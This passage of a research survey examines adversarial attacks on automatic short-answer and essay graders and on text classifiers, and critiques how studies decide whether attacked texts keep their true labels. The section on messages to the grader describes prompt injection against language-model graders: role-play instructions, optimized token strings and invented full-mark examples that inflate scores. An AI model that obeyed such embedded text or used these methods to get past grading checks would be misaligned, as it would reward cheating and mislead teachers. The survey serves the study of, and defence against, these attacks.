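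It is harder to say whether shuffled answers are wrong. In their opening example, Ding and colleagues accept the single word "bamboo" as an answer to what pandas like to eat. They also accept spelling and grammar mistakes that leave an answer understandable. Yet they treat "Pandas like to eat bamboo" as wrong when its words are out of order. It is hard to see why a marker who accepts "bamboo" should reject the same word mixed in with four others. A random shuffle also leaves a one-word answer unchanged, and leaves a three-word answer unchanged one time in six.

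Shuffling does more damage to the longer answers that students wrote for this collection. If an answer has n different words, two adjacent words stay adjacent and in the same order with probability 1/n, which is 2% for an answer of fifty words. The question about pandas and koalas depends on which animal eats what, and a reader of the shuffled text can't tell which animal the student said eats eucalyptus. For another question, which asks for two ways to improve an experiment on plastics, a generous marker might still pick out "more" and "trials" and guess what the student meant.

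How often a shuffled answer is wrong depends on whether the marking rules reward words or statements. *UnNatural Language Inference* (Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) provides some indirect evidence in favour of statements. It reports that language models largely keep their output when the words of a sentence are scrambled, whereas people struggle with such sentences. However, the models in that study had to judge how two sentences relate, a task that is more sensitive to word order than searching for one key term. Most of the shuffled exam answers probably deserve a zero, but having people mark a few hundred of them would have settled the question.

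The doubt also matters for training, because the best defence Ding and colleagues found for their first system was to add shuffled answers to its training data as wrong answers. If some of these deserved a point, the system would learn to mark down garbled writing as well as missing knowledge. The researchers warn that such defences can discriminate against students who make many language errors.

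Laarmann-Quante and colleagues define adversarial answers as ones that human raters would clearly recognize as wrong, but they did not ask any raters. A model trained on 300 English answers per question accepted almost everything on two of the three questions, so the researchers gave it random German, French and Spanish text, and it accepted nearly all of that too. Raters were hardly needed to confirm that this text was wrong. The model had probably never learned to reject anything, since only 14% and 17% of its training answers to those questions had a score of 0. Test answers with the safest labels tend to be the least like what a student would do. The model's failure here is real, but it is weak evidence about cheating because no student would hand in such an answer.

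The same researchers also repeated the adjective and adverb attack from the previous section, but started only from answers that raters had scored zero. This excluded the partly correct originals that caused problems in the seven-grader study. But their program put an adjective next to every noun instead of inserting one word per answer, which gave each answer more chances to gain a point.

### Phrases placed before a wrong answer

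A student could also learn one short phrase and put it in front of every answer. *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (Filighera, Steuer and Rensing, 2020) describes a program that searches for such phrases. It starts with a few filler words and keeps replacing them with words that push a grading model towards "correct". The researchers ran the search on 1,227 wrong answers about electricity, then tried the best phrases on a BERT model that graded SciEntsBank, the collection of school science answers used in the later adjective study.

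| Test set | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted with the best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| New answers | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| New questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| New subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% |

The phrases don't answer any science question. Several contain a negating word, which could in principle turn a false statement into a true one. That risk is small here because the researchers attacked only answers labeled "incorrect", and putting a negation before an irrelevant or incomplete answer will seldom make it right. They left out answers labeled "contradictory" because the model recognized just 18 of those 1,049 answers even without an attack.

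As in the adjective study, some of the original answers may have been partly right. Filighera and colleagues observe that many of the answers that fooled the model showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic. In their example, the question is how to find out which of two minerals is harder, and the reference answer is that the harder mineral will scratch the other. The student wrote a broken sentence about a scratch, which may have deserved partial credit even before it was altered.

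This weakens the most striking claim in the paper. If a model accepts 37.5% of wrong answers, a student who answers a share p of the questions correctly can expect to pass at a threshold of 50% when

p + 0.375 × (1 − p) = 0.5

which gives p = 0.2. A second BERT model accepted half of the wrong answers to new questions when they began with its best phrase, so p fell to zero and the researchers concluded that a student could pass without one correct answer. The calculation assumes that this student's wrong answers resemble those in the dataset. Someone who knows nothing would write worse ones, and the phrase would presumably rescue fewer of them.

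In *Fooling it*, another paper from the same year, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing used human attackers. Students on a university course in educational technology had a week to send answers to a BERT grader through a web page, which showed them only the class the grader chose. For each answer, they also entered the class they thought was right. The label therefore came from the attacker, who at least knew what the answer was supposed to mean.

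The students submitted 619 usable answers and considered 262 of them correct, 328 incorrect and 29 contradictory. The model accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers, or 13.4%, and 10 of the 29 contradictory ones. The researchers treat 13.4% as a lower bound on how often the students could get incorrect answers accepted, because most stopped submitting wrong answers once they had found a trick that worked. The model also failed to accept half of the answers the students considered correct.

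The students who labelled these answers were also looking for the model's mistakes and could earn bonus points for reporting interesting ones, so they had a reason to disagree with the model in doubtful cases. For a question about why a seed's root grows first, one student labelled as correct an answer saying that the seed needs liquid. A two-word answer naming only the plant and water was labelled wrong, although a lenient teacher could read it as the reference answer, "to get water for the plant". The paper does not report that anyone else checked the students' labels.

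### Guessing in a medical exam

*Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses real exam data from medical schools in the United States and Canada, including 36,735 student answers to 71 questions. The exam describes a patient and asks, for example, for the most likely diagnosis. A system called ACTA marks each answer by finding the most similar one that a person has already marked and copying its mark if the two are similar enough.

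The researchers simulated what a student might write without knowing the answer. Some answers were random words copied from the case description, some were summaries of the case written by ChatGPT, and others combined the right answer with plausible wrong ones. The researchers labeled them all as incorrect.

| Strategy | Simulated answers | Accepted by ACTA | Accepted after training on all three strategies | Accepted after training on the other two |
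|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the case | 14,657 | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Summary of the case | 573 | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Right and wrong answers mixed | 584 | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% |

Three of the 15,814 simulated answers exactly matched real correct answers. The researchers decided to tolerate these three errors and kept the label "incorrect". This is reasonable for the acceptance rates, because ACTA accepted roughly 1,250 simulated answers in all and three make no visible difference.

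But an exact match misses a correct answer that has one extra word or is phrased in a way nobody used in the training data. ACTA also accepts an answer because it closely resembles a real correct one, so any right answers the researchers overlooked would mostly be among those 1,250. A physician could probably read them all in a day.

Even three wrong labels can do harm once they enter the training data. The researchers retrained ACTA with 70% of the simulated answers marked as incorrect. If one of the three was among them, the training data now contains the same phrase labelled both correct and incorrect. ACTA's accuracy on real answers stayed high overall, but a student who writes that phrase could still lose the mark.

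The mixed answers differ in that each contains the right answer. They count as wrong only under the exam's scoring guidelines. The rule makes sense because someone who lists four diagnoses when asked for the most likely one has not chosen. The true label depends on the task's rules, so here it is "incorrect", but the same text might earn full or partial marks in an exam without that rule.

The highest acceptance rate in the table, for mixed answers, therefore reflects a different kind of error from the other two. ACTA has found the right diagnosis in a mixed answer but failed to apply a rule about lists, whereas when it accepts random words from the case, it detects a diagnosis that isn't there. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baldwin and colleagues with a similar pattern, in which listing several answers worked 57% of the time and the other strategies worked between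 6% and 16% of the time.

They also had GPT-4 mark 100 answers of each type. It accepted 11% of the answers made from words in the case, 3% of the summaries and 1% of the mixed answers. As the paper describes it, the prompt included the question and the answer but not the rule about lists. For one mixed answer it accepted, GPT-4 gave the reason that the extra disease did not invalidate the correct diagnosis. A human marker who had not seen the guidelines might well have accepted it for the same reason.

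### Essays and scores

Essays usually get a score on a scale, and almost any substantial edit could move it a little, so requiring exactly the same true label would rule out nearly all such edits. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, instead made edits that ought to lower the score and checked whether scoring models lowered it too.

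The study used school essays on eight topics and changed up to a quarter of each one. Some edits added song lyrics, encyclopedia sentences or false statements, and others deleted sentences, shuffled them or broke the grammar. Of the five models tested, one that relies on hand-chosen features of the text scored about 82% of the altered essays higher than the originals, while the most robust model did so for about 7%.

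The researchers surveyed 200 people to confirm that the edits made the essays worse. One group saw the original essay with its score and then scored the altered version, while the other scored both versions. The survey covered eight of the fifteen kinds of edit, chosen from cases the models had handled badly.

| Edit | Raters who scored it lower | Raters who scored it higher | Average drop in score |
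|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences shuffled | 68.6% | 14.5% | 24.2% |
| Grammar broken | 91.3% | 6.2% | 39.5% |
| Related encyclopedia text added | 87.2% | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Sentences repeated | 71.6% | 13.6% | 15.6% |
| False statements added | 79.9% | 10.6% | 23.9% |
| True but irrelevant statements added | 88.6% | 8.6% | 29.2% |
| Song lyrics added | 91.8% | 3.2% | 32.8% |
| Random sentences deleted | 87.2% | 11.3% | 38.2% |

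The paper states that all the raters always scored the altered essay lower. That is true of the averages, but between 3% and 15% of raters gave the altered essay a higher score. When sentences were shuffled, nearly a third of raters did not lower the score. The rows for added encyclopedia text and deleted sentences contain exactly the same numbers, which looks like a copying error.

The researchers had assumed that false statements should lower an essay's score more than true but irrelevant ones, but the raters in the survey took off more for the true statements. The difference might come from the particular essays or sentences, but it shows that deducing a score from the way a text was made can be unreliable. The first group's ratings may also exaggerate the drops, because people who see an essay with its score and then a damaged copy can easily guess what the researchers expect.

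With classes, a model's output on an altered text is either right or wrong. With scores, the error has a size:

error = (f(x') − f(x)) − (h(x') − h(x))

Suppose that raters lower an essay's score from 8 to 6 and the model lowers it from 8 to 7. The error is (−1) − (−2) = 1, because the model lowered the score by one point too little. Counting successful attacks would require setting a minimum error, which should be larger than the usual gap between two human markers. Kabra and colleagues report how often and how far each model's scores rose or fell, but they set no such minimum.

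They also needed exact scores to train on the altered essays. They took each original score and subtracted the average drop from the survey, which in their example was two points for broken grammar. An essay that originally scored 1 would then get -1, below the minimum score of zero, unless the program raised negative scores to zero. Even when the average drop is right for the whole set, it can be wrong for most of the essays in it. The training improved the models only marginally, and rough labels may be partly why.

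The researchers generated some nonsense essays with a program that strings together obscure words, and held that these should ideally score zero. But the lowest possible scores on two of the eight topics are 1 and 2, so nonsense essays on those topics can't be given a zero.

### Messages to the grader

A language model that grades from a prompt reads the student's answer together with its own instructions. A student can exploit this by adding text addressed to the grader, which is called prompt injection. The added text doesn't address the question, so the answer is as right or wrong as it was before, unless the text supplies part of the solution. A school might give such a submission zero for cheating, but that lowers the true grade, so a grader that raises the grade makes an even larger error.

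*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added text to the grading prompt and left the student's answer unchanged. In one version, a program searched for a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that pushed the model towards a chosen grade. In the other, the researchers wrote a short role-play instruction. Averaged across seven open-weight models, the role-play instruction succeeded in 38% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the 20-token strings in 15% to 28%.

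This construction keeps the true grade unchanged, but partly by giving the attacker more access than a student has. The adversarial text usually came at the end of the whole grading prompt, while students control only their own answers. On one dataset of Chinese exam problems, the role-play text worked 49% of the time in that position, 30% directly after the student's answer, and 15% directly before it.

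Four of the five datasets contain maths problems without student answers, so the researchers had 42 language models answer them as "virtual students". The paper does not explain who or what gave these answers their original grades. For simple arithmetic problems, a program could compare the final number with the solution, but answers to longer exam problems can also contain errors in the working.

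The success rate also overstates the attack's effect, because it counts every output that contains the target grade, even when the model would have given that grade anyway. For the optimized strings on one set of school problems, the success rate was over 35%, while the share of wrong answers marked correct rose by over 15 percentage points. The increase is closer to the share of failures the attack caused.

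Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, gave the attacker no more access than a student would have. They took 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions, on subjects from chemistry to essay writing, and added text only to the answers. The same text had to work for many questions, since students don't know exam questions in advance. The five graders included GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the attacks raised the score in 56.9% of cases.

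The researchers produced the text in three ways, and the true grade is more certain in some than in others. They wrote some messages by hand, in terms general enough to fit any question without answering it. They had a language model write others and improve them according to the scores they achieved. Its instructions explicitly forbade it to answer the questions, which would have been the most obvious way for a message to deserve marks. The third method puts 32 invented grading examples, all with full marks, before the student's answer to make the grader more generous.

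No such ban covers the invented examples, and they do contain subject matter. The one printed in the paper pairs a blank answer to a question about a type of neural network with an explanation of why it deserves full marks, and the explanation describes how the network works. One of the datasets consists of questions on artificial intelligence, so this text could supply something that a student's answer lacked. However, a human marker would see that the text belonged to another question, and it can't be the main reason the attack succeeds. With the small model Qwen3-4B as grader, the examples raised 59% of the scores on the artificial intelligence questions and at least 83% on each of the other three datasets, where such an explanation is of no use. Examples from unrelated subjects would still be better.

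Li and colleagues ignore the true grade when they count successes. They had reliable grades for the answers, either from the datasets or from two experts, with a third to settle disagreements. But they count an attack as a success whenever the grader gives a higher score than before, even if the added text only corrected a mark that had been too low. An attack on an answer that already had full marks counts as a failure.

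Some scores may also have risen by chance, since a language model can give the same answer different scores on different runs. The researchers graded everything five times and averaged the results, which makes the overall rate more stable but does not remove the chance rises. This matters most for low rates, such as those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stayed below 10% for the handwritten and the automatically improved messages. Grading the unaltered answers again would show how often scores rise without any attack. The researchers also have expert grades, so they could count only the cases in which the added text raised a score above what the answer deserved.

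## Swapped words and the automatic checks on meaning

TextFooler is one of the synonym substitution attacks, which replace words with supposed synonyms. These attacks may test hundreds or thousands of versions of one text, too many for a person to read, so they rely on automatic checks of similarity. The best-known experiments attacked BERT and older networks, but researchers still use the same checks when they attack newer systems.

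### How TextFooler chooses a word

Jin and colleagues designed TextFooler for an attacker who can submit texts to a model and see its confidence in each class, but cannot look inside it. The program works in five steps:

1. It deletes each word of the text in turn and records how much the model's output changes. It ranks the words by this effect and drops very common ones such as "the".
2. For the highest-ranked word, it looks up the 50 closest words in an embedding, a table that gives every word a list of numbers. It discards those below a similarity threshold.
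3. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and compares the new version with the old one, using a program called the Universal Sentence Encoder. If the two are too dissimilar, it discards the candidate.
5. If any candidate changes the model's output, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

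### Similarity as an angle

The numbers in an embedding come from the contexts in which words appear. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear near "film" and near "weather":

| Word | Near "film" | Near "weather" |
|---|---|---|
| good | 4 | 3 |
| bad | 3 | 4 |
| riveting | 5 | 0 |

Each row is a vector, which one can draw as an arrow. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows, which are all 5 here:

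cos(good, bad) = (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

cos(good, riveting) = (4 × 5 + 3 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.80

By this measure, "bad" is a better replacement for "good" than "riveting" is, because people call both films and weather good or bad but rarely call weather riveting. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found the same pattern in a widely used embedding, where the nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

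TextFooler uses their remedy, counter-fitting, which adjusts a finished embedding with the help of lists of known synonyms and opposites. Each pair of opposites adds a cost of

max(0, 1 − d), where d = 1 − cos

and the program shifts the vectors to bring the total cost down. "Good" and "bad" in the table have d = 0.04 and so a cost of 0.96, which falls to zero once the arrows stand at right angles. Other terms in the cost pull synonyms together and keep words close to their old neighbours. After this treatment, "cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the nearest neighbours of "expensive". But those of "British" now included "London" and "BBC", which are not synonyms for it. Few words have anything like 50 synonyms, so a list of the 50 nearest words will contain many such associates.

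The Universal Sentence Encoder represents a sentence as a vector, as an embedding does for a word, and TextFooler's sentence check also limits the angle between vectors. According to comments in TextAttack, a software library that reproduces published attacks, the TextFooler paper gives a word threshold of 0.7, but the released code used 0.5. The code also left out a division by π in the sentence check. This omission made the check stricter, because it allowed an angle of only half a radian (a cosine of 0.878), whereas the intended formula would have allowed a right angle.

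However, the check compares each new version with the previous one, not the original, so small changes can add up. In the worst case, three swaps close together could turn the arrow by 1.5 radians, leaving a cosine of 0.07 with the original. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence check for texts shorter than 15 words.

Jin and colleagues tried the attack without the sentence check. BERT's accuracy under attack fell from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB, a collection of long film reviews, and from 11.5% to 6.2% on single sentences from reviews, so the check had been stopping few attacks. It did improve the choice of words. For example, the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the check was used and with "diction" when it was removed.

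They also list errors that got through, such as "testify" for "shows". The most serious one comes from a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid in a red hat is running" implies "A kid is running" but not "A girl is running", so replacing "kid" with "girl" in the second sentence changes the true label.

### Thresholds based on human ratings

Morris and colleagues showed crowd workers original and altered texts side by side, with the changes highlighted. The workers rated how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, which searches with a genetic algorithm, averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic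 ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's output changed from positive to negative, and many readers might also consider the altered review negative.

The researchers then looked for thresholds that matched human judgement. They set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, based on ratings of word pairs, and the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98, based on ratings of whole passages. They measured sentence similarity with a different encoder, so the 0.98 is not directly comparable with TextFooler's 0.878. They also added LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, and attacked BERT again with the same search method. Finally, they removed one check at a time.

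| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter checks | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Attack success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success rate, stricter checks | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| … without the grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| … without the sentence threshold | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
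| … without the word threshold | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold accounts for most of the drop in the attack's success. Without it, the attack succeeded slightly more often on IMDB than TextFooler itself, even with the sentence threshold and the grammar checker still in place. So on long reviews, even a sentence threshold of 0.98 hardly hinders an attack that has no word threshold.

Looser checks also explain why TextFooler had seemed better than the earlier genetic attack. On sentence pairs from the SNLI collection, Jin and colleagues reported success rates of 95.8% for TextFooler and 70.0% for the genetic attack. But TextFooler accepted replacement words with a similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack required at least 0.75. When Morris and colleagues applied the same checks to both search methods, the genetic search succeeded more often, at 95.0% against 91.1% under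 the loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. However, it needed over 40 times as many queries to the model.

Morris and colleagues found that training on the altered texts did not significantly change robustness, whether the texts came from TextFooler or from the stricter version. They trained five models on each set of texts. Jin and colleagues had earlier found that such training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on review sentences, but robustness varied so much from run to run that Morris and colleagues think this gain may have come from a single model that happened to be more robust.

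### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Replacement words can also come from dictionaries. The PWWS attack takes them from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms by sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to speak well of something, so "commend" could replace it. But PWWS ignores which sense is meant, so it can also use "urge", which WordNet lists under a different sense of "recommend".

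Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 news texts that PWWS had altered to fool a BERT model. Of the 26,600 replacement words, 20.2% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the text, 75.4% matched a different sense of it, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. These percentages are approximate because a program decided which sense each original word had, and such programs make mistakes.

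Chiang and Lee require the attack to preserve a text's meaning, which is stricter than preserving its label, so these figures don't mean that three quarters of the texts lost their label. The model sorted news into world, sports, business, and science and technology, and a sports story keeps its label when "urge" replaces "recommend".

Chiang and Lee found even fewer synonyms in the embedding that TextFooler uses. Among the 30 nearest neighbours of an attacked word, on average 0.2 were synonyms in the right sense and 1.0 in another sense. About 27 had no relation to the word listed in WordNet. WordNet's lists are short, so some of those 27 may be good replacements, but they did not have people rate the words.

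They then tested whether a word threshold can separate right-sense synonyms from various bad swaps. Their measure combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds. Precision is the share of accepted swaps that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that the filter accepts. A perfect filter scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Kind of bad swap | Score of the word filter |
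|---|---|
| Opposites | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The result for opposites is partly circular, because Mrkšić and colleagues had pushed apart the pairs that WordNet lists as opposites, and Chiang and Lee took their opposites from WordNet too. We can learn little from the score about opposites that WordNet leaves out.

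The score for other forms of the same word is below 0.5 because "recommends" is closer to "recommend" than a true synonym is. Raising the threshold therefore favours such changes, which often break the grammar but seldom alter the label. In one review, Morris and colleagues' stricter attack changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which switched BERT's output from negative to positive. Any reader would still call the review negative, so this is a real failure of the model.

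The sentence filter did worse than the word filter. In Chiang and Lee's tests, replacing words with their opposites lowered the sentence similarity about as much as replacing them with right-sense synonyms. Even when words were swapped for random common ones, the similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, and attacks often set their thresholds at around 0.85 or lower. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) report that "This movie is so good" has a similarity of 0.90 with "This movie is so bad" and 0.89 with "This movie is so tasty", both above 0.878. They attribute the fault to training encoders to predict words or sentences from their surroundings, since "good" and "bad" occur in the same surroundings.

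The grammar checker also misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to a wrong form. LanguageTool then found 0.97 errors per text. Morris and colleagues had reported no new grammatical errors under their stricter checks, but they used LanguageTool both to filter the texts and to count the errors.

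### Stricter edits tested on readers

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, tightened the rules after finding label changes in TextFooler's output. The attack had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in one film review and "unwise" with "sensible" in another. They also tried the attack on BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. One question asked whether 1 is a prime factor of every number, and the attack had changed "prime factors" in the passage to "incipient factors", so the passage no longer contained the information needed to answer the question.

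Their version uses a smaller dictionary of synonyms and changes at most 10% of the words. A replacement must be the same part of speech as the original word, keep sentence similarity at 0.7 or more, and not make the text much less predictable to GPT-2. In BoolQ passages, the attack must not change content words that appear in the question.

Ivgi and Berant tested the rules on 25 graduate students in language processing. They took 250 texts and made two altered versions of each, one with random swaps that the rules allow and one with swaps chosen to fool the model. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of a text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

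| Texts | Original | Random swaps | Swaps chosen to fool the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| SST-2 review sentences | 97.0% | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| BoolQ questions | 89.0% | 91.5% | 83.5% |

This study measures the label directly, whereas Morris and colleagues had asked about meaning. Random swaps did almost no harm, and the chosen swaps did slightly more.

The sample apparently included attempts that did not fool the model, which makes the attack appear to preserve labels more often than it does. On SST-2, only about 11 in every 100 texts were successes, meaning that the model classified them correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. If the whole 2.6-point drop in the students' accuracy came from those texts, nearly a quarter of them would have lost their true label. On IMDB, where about 52 in every 100 texts were successes, the same calculation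 gives only 4%.

Under these rules, the attack still cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 93.4% to 41.2%, a success rate of about 56%, compared with 13.9% for Morris and colleagues' stricter attack. Some of that difference may come from Ivgi and Berant's better search method, which can return to options it passed over earlier. Still, a set of edits can preserve nearly all labels and leave an attack much more room than the thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 do.

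Training on these edits also worked better. When new adversarial texts were generated at every training step, BERT's accuracy under attack on IMDB rose from 41.2% to 78.9%, and its accuracy on unaltered texts rose slightly. When the texts were generated once before training, as Jin and Morris and their colleagues had done, accuracy under attack rose only to 54.3%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from generating the texts during training, and nobody has measured how much comes from cleaner labels.

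### Valid texts that strict checks reject

Changing "Saturday" to "Sunday" in a report on a football match makes the report false, but the report is still sports news. A strict check on meaning should reject this edit, but someone testing a topic classifier should want to keep it.

The difference affects how to read the harshest estimate of these attacks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful texts from four attacks did not preserve meaning. They had crowd workers rate single swaps, each shown in a short extract, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps averaged above 5, which stands for "somewhat agree". Hauser and colleagues then counted a text as valid only if every swap in it was valid, and they treated the swaps as independent. A text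 with three swaps would be valid with a probability of

0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24 ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4%. Averaged over the numbers of swaps that TextFooler actually made, the estimate was around 4%.

This rule is much too strict as a test of the label. In one review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens". That swap alone would make the text invalid, although it hardly changes the review's opinion of the film. Hauser and colleagues themselves consider the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 too strict, because workers had accepted some swaps with lower scores.

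Herel and colleagues' ratings suggest how many good texts the strict thresholds reject. Five annotators judged whether altered texts had a similar meaning to the originals. When only texts with a similar meaning counted, TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to 41.5% on Rotten Tomatoes, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp, a collection of longer customer reviews. Morris and colleagues' stricter attack had reached 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes and 5.3% on Yelp. The strict thresholds seem to have removed few good texts on Yelp, but they may have removed most of them on Rotten Tomatoes.

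The two studies attacked different models, so the gap is only a rough guide. The wording of the question also affects people's answers. Morris and colleagues warn that people readily call two texts "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed, so the 41.5% is probably too high.

### Checks aimed at the label

Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, replaced the similarity threshold with a test of the class. They trained a separate language model on the texts of each class. Each model gives the probability L of a replacement phrase in its context, and the filter computes

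R = L(phrase, original class) / L(phrase, most likely other class)

The filter accepts a phrase only if R is at least 1. Suppose the model of positive reviews assigns "unconvincing" a probability of 0.001 in a sentence, and the model of negative reviews assigns it 0.01. Then R = 0.1, and the filter rejects the word as a replacement in a positive review. Changing "Saturday" to "Sunday" in a sports report would probably pass, since both days are common in sports news.

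This filter is weak because it learns from the same kind of data as the model under attack. If a neutral word is more common in negative reviews, the filter and the model may both treat it as a sign of a negative review. The filter would then reject a valid edit that exposes this fault in the model. *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (2024) applies the filter to essays, with scores as the classes. It may work less well there, because essays with neighbouring scores use much the same words.

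Herel and colleagues kept the similarity threshold but built a new encoder from seven small classifiers, each trained on labelled texts. It gives "so good" and "so bad" a similarity of 0.63, and "so good" and "so tasty" a similarity of 0.95. When TextFooler used this encoder, its success rate after human rating rose from 41.5% to 61.4% on Rotten Tomatoes and from 7.2% to 36.7% on Yelp. The classifiers had trained on film and Yelp reviews, which probably helped. On offensive tweets, the rate rose from 20.4% to 30.7%. Annotators still rejected more than half of the apparent successes on Yelp.

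Many researchers still rely on similarity scores. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used TextFooler on research papers submitted to AI reviewers and took a similarity of 0.9885 as a sign that the altered papers kept their meaning. *destroR* (2025), a set of attacks on Bangla text, uses a sentence-similarity threshold, but it acknowledges that the score can be too high for very short texts and that people have not yet checked the labels.

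Newer encoders have the same fault. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a test on a long sentence about funding for scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A threshold of 0.97 would therefore accept the negation and reject the harmless change.

Language models do encode the difference between synonyms and opposites. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity doesn't capture this difference, but a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations can recover it. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trains a classifier to sort Turkish word pairs into synonyms, opposites and members of the same category. Such a classifier could replace the word threshold in an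 attack. It would reject swapping "good" for "bad", but it would also reject swapping "Saturday" for "Sunday", even when that swap wouldn't change the label, because it has no information about the task.

A large language model can take the task into account if the researcher asks it whether the correct answer has changed. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) had GPT-5 rate how well edits preserved meaning, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changes of format scored 1.000 and edits that made a text sound more authoritative scored 0.717, but a score of 0.717 doesn't show whether the correct answer changed. *S1-Evo* (2026) had three language models judge whether the correct answer had changed under the task's rules, and on average they found it unchanged in 96.75% of cases. This method is much closer to what label preservation requires, but the judges may make some of the same mistakes as the model under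 attack, so people should still label a sample of the texts.

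## What readers say when they relabel attacked texts

When people label attacked texts, the results differ widely between studies, even for the same attack. In one study, readers gave the original label to 93% of the film reviews altered by TextFooler, and in another to only 41%. Much of this variation comes from how researchers handle readers' mistakes and disagreements.

### Changed labels and readers' mistakes

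For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy surveyed 378 adults. They took reviews of up to 50 words from three collections of film and customer reviews, and used nine attacks on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to alter them. Participants labelled altered and unaltered reviews as positive or negative, in mixed order. At this stage, no participant saw two versions of the same review.

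Readers gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts. The attacks didn't necessarily change the label of the other 28%, because readers also disagreed with the gold label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. Subtracting 11 from 28 doesn't give the share of labels the attacks changed, because a reader who misjudges a text whose label has changed may give the original label by accident.

Suppose that readers err on 11.22% of texts, whatever the true label and whether or not anyone has altered them. If the attacks changed the label of a share p of the texts, then

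0.8878 × (1 − p) + 0.1122 × p = 0.7186

0.8878 − 0.7756p = 0.7186

which gives p = 0.218, or about 22%. Sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 18% to 25%.

The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful, because the altered texts were harder to read. Readers rated their clarity at 2.60 on a four-point scale, against 3.44 for unaltered texts. If readers misjudged 20% of the altered texts instead of 11%, the attacks would have changed the true label of just under 14% of them. Even if the attacks changed no labels, the match would still be 71.86% if readers had to guess on 44% of the altered texts.

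The estimate could also be too low. A review is probably harder to judge when a new word contradicts the rest of it. If readers gave the original label to 30% of the reviews whose label had changed, p would be 29%. Confusing texts are no better for the attacker than texts whose label has changed, because an adversarial text needs a clear true label.

The same formula gives an estimate for each attack. The last column shows how well readers thought each attack preserved meaning, which they rated elsewhere in the survey from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

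| Attack | Answers | Original label given | Estimated share of changed labels | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 88 | 87.5% | 2% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 205 | 86.8% | 3% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 192 | 85.9% | 4% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 101 | 84.2% | 6% | 2.67 |
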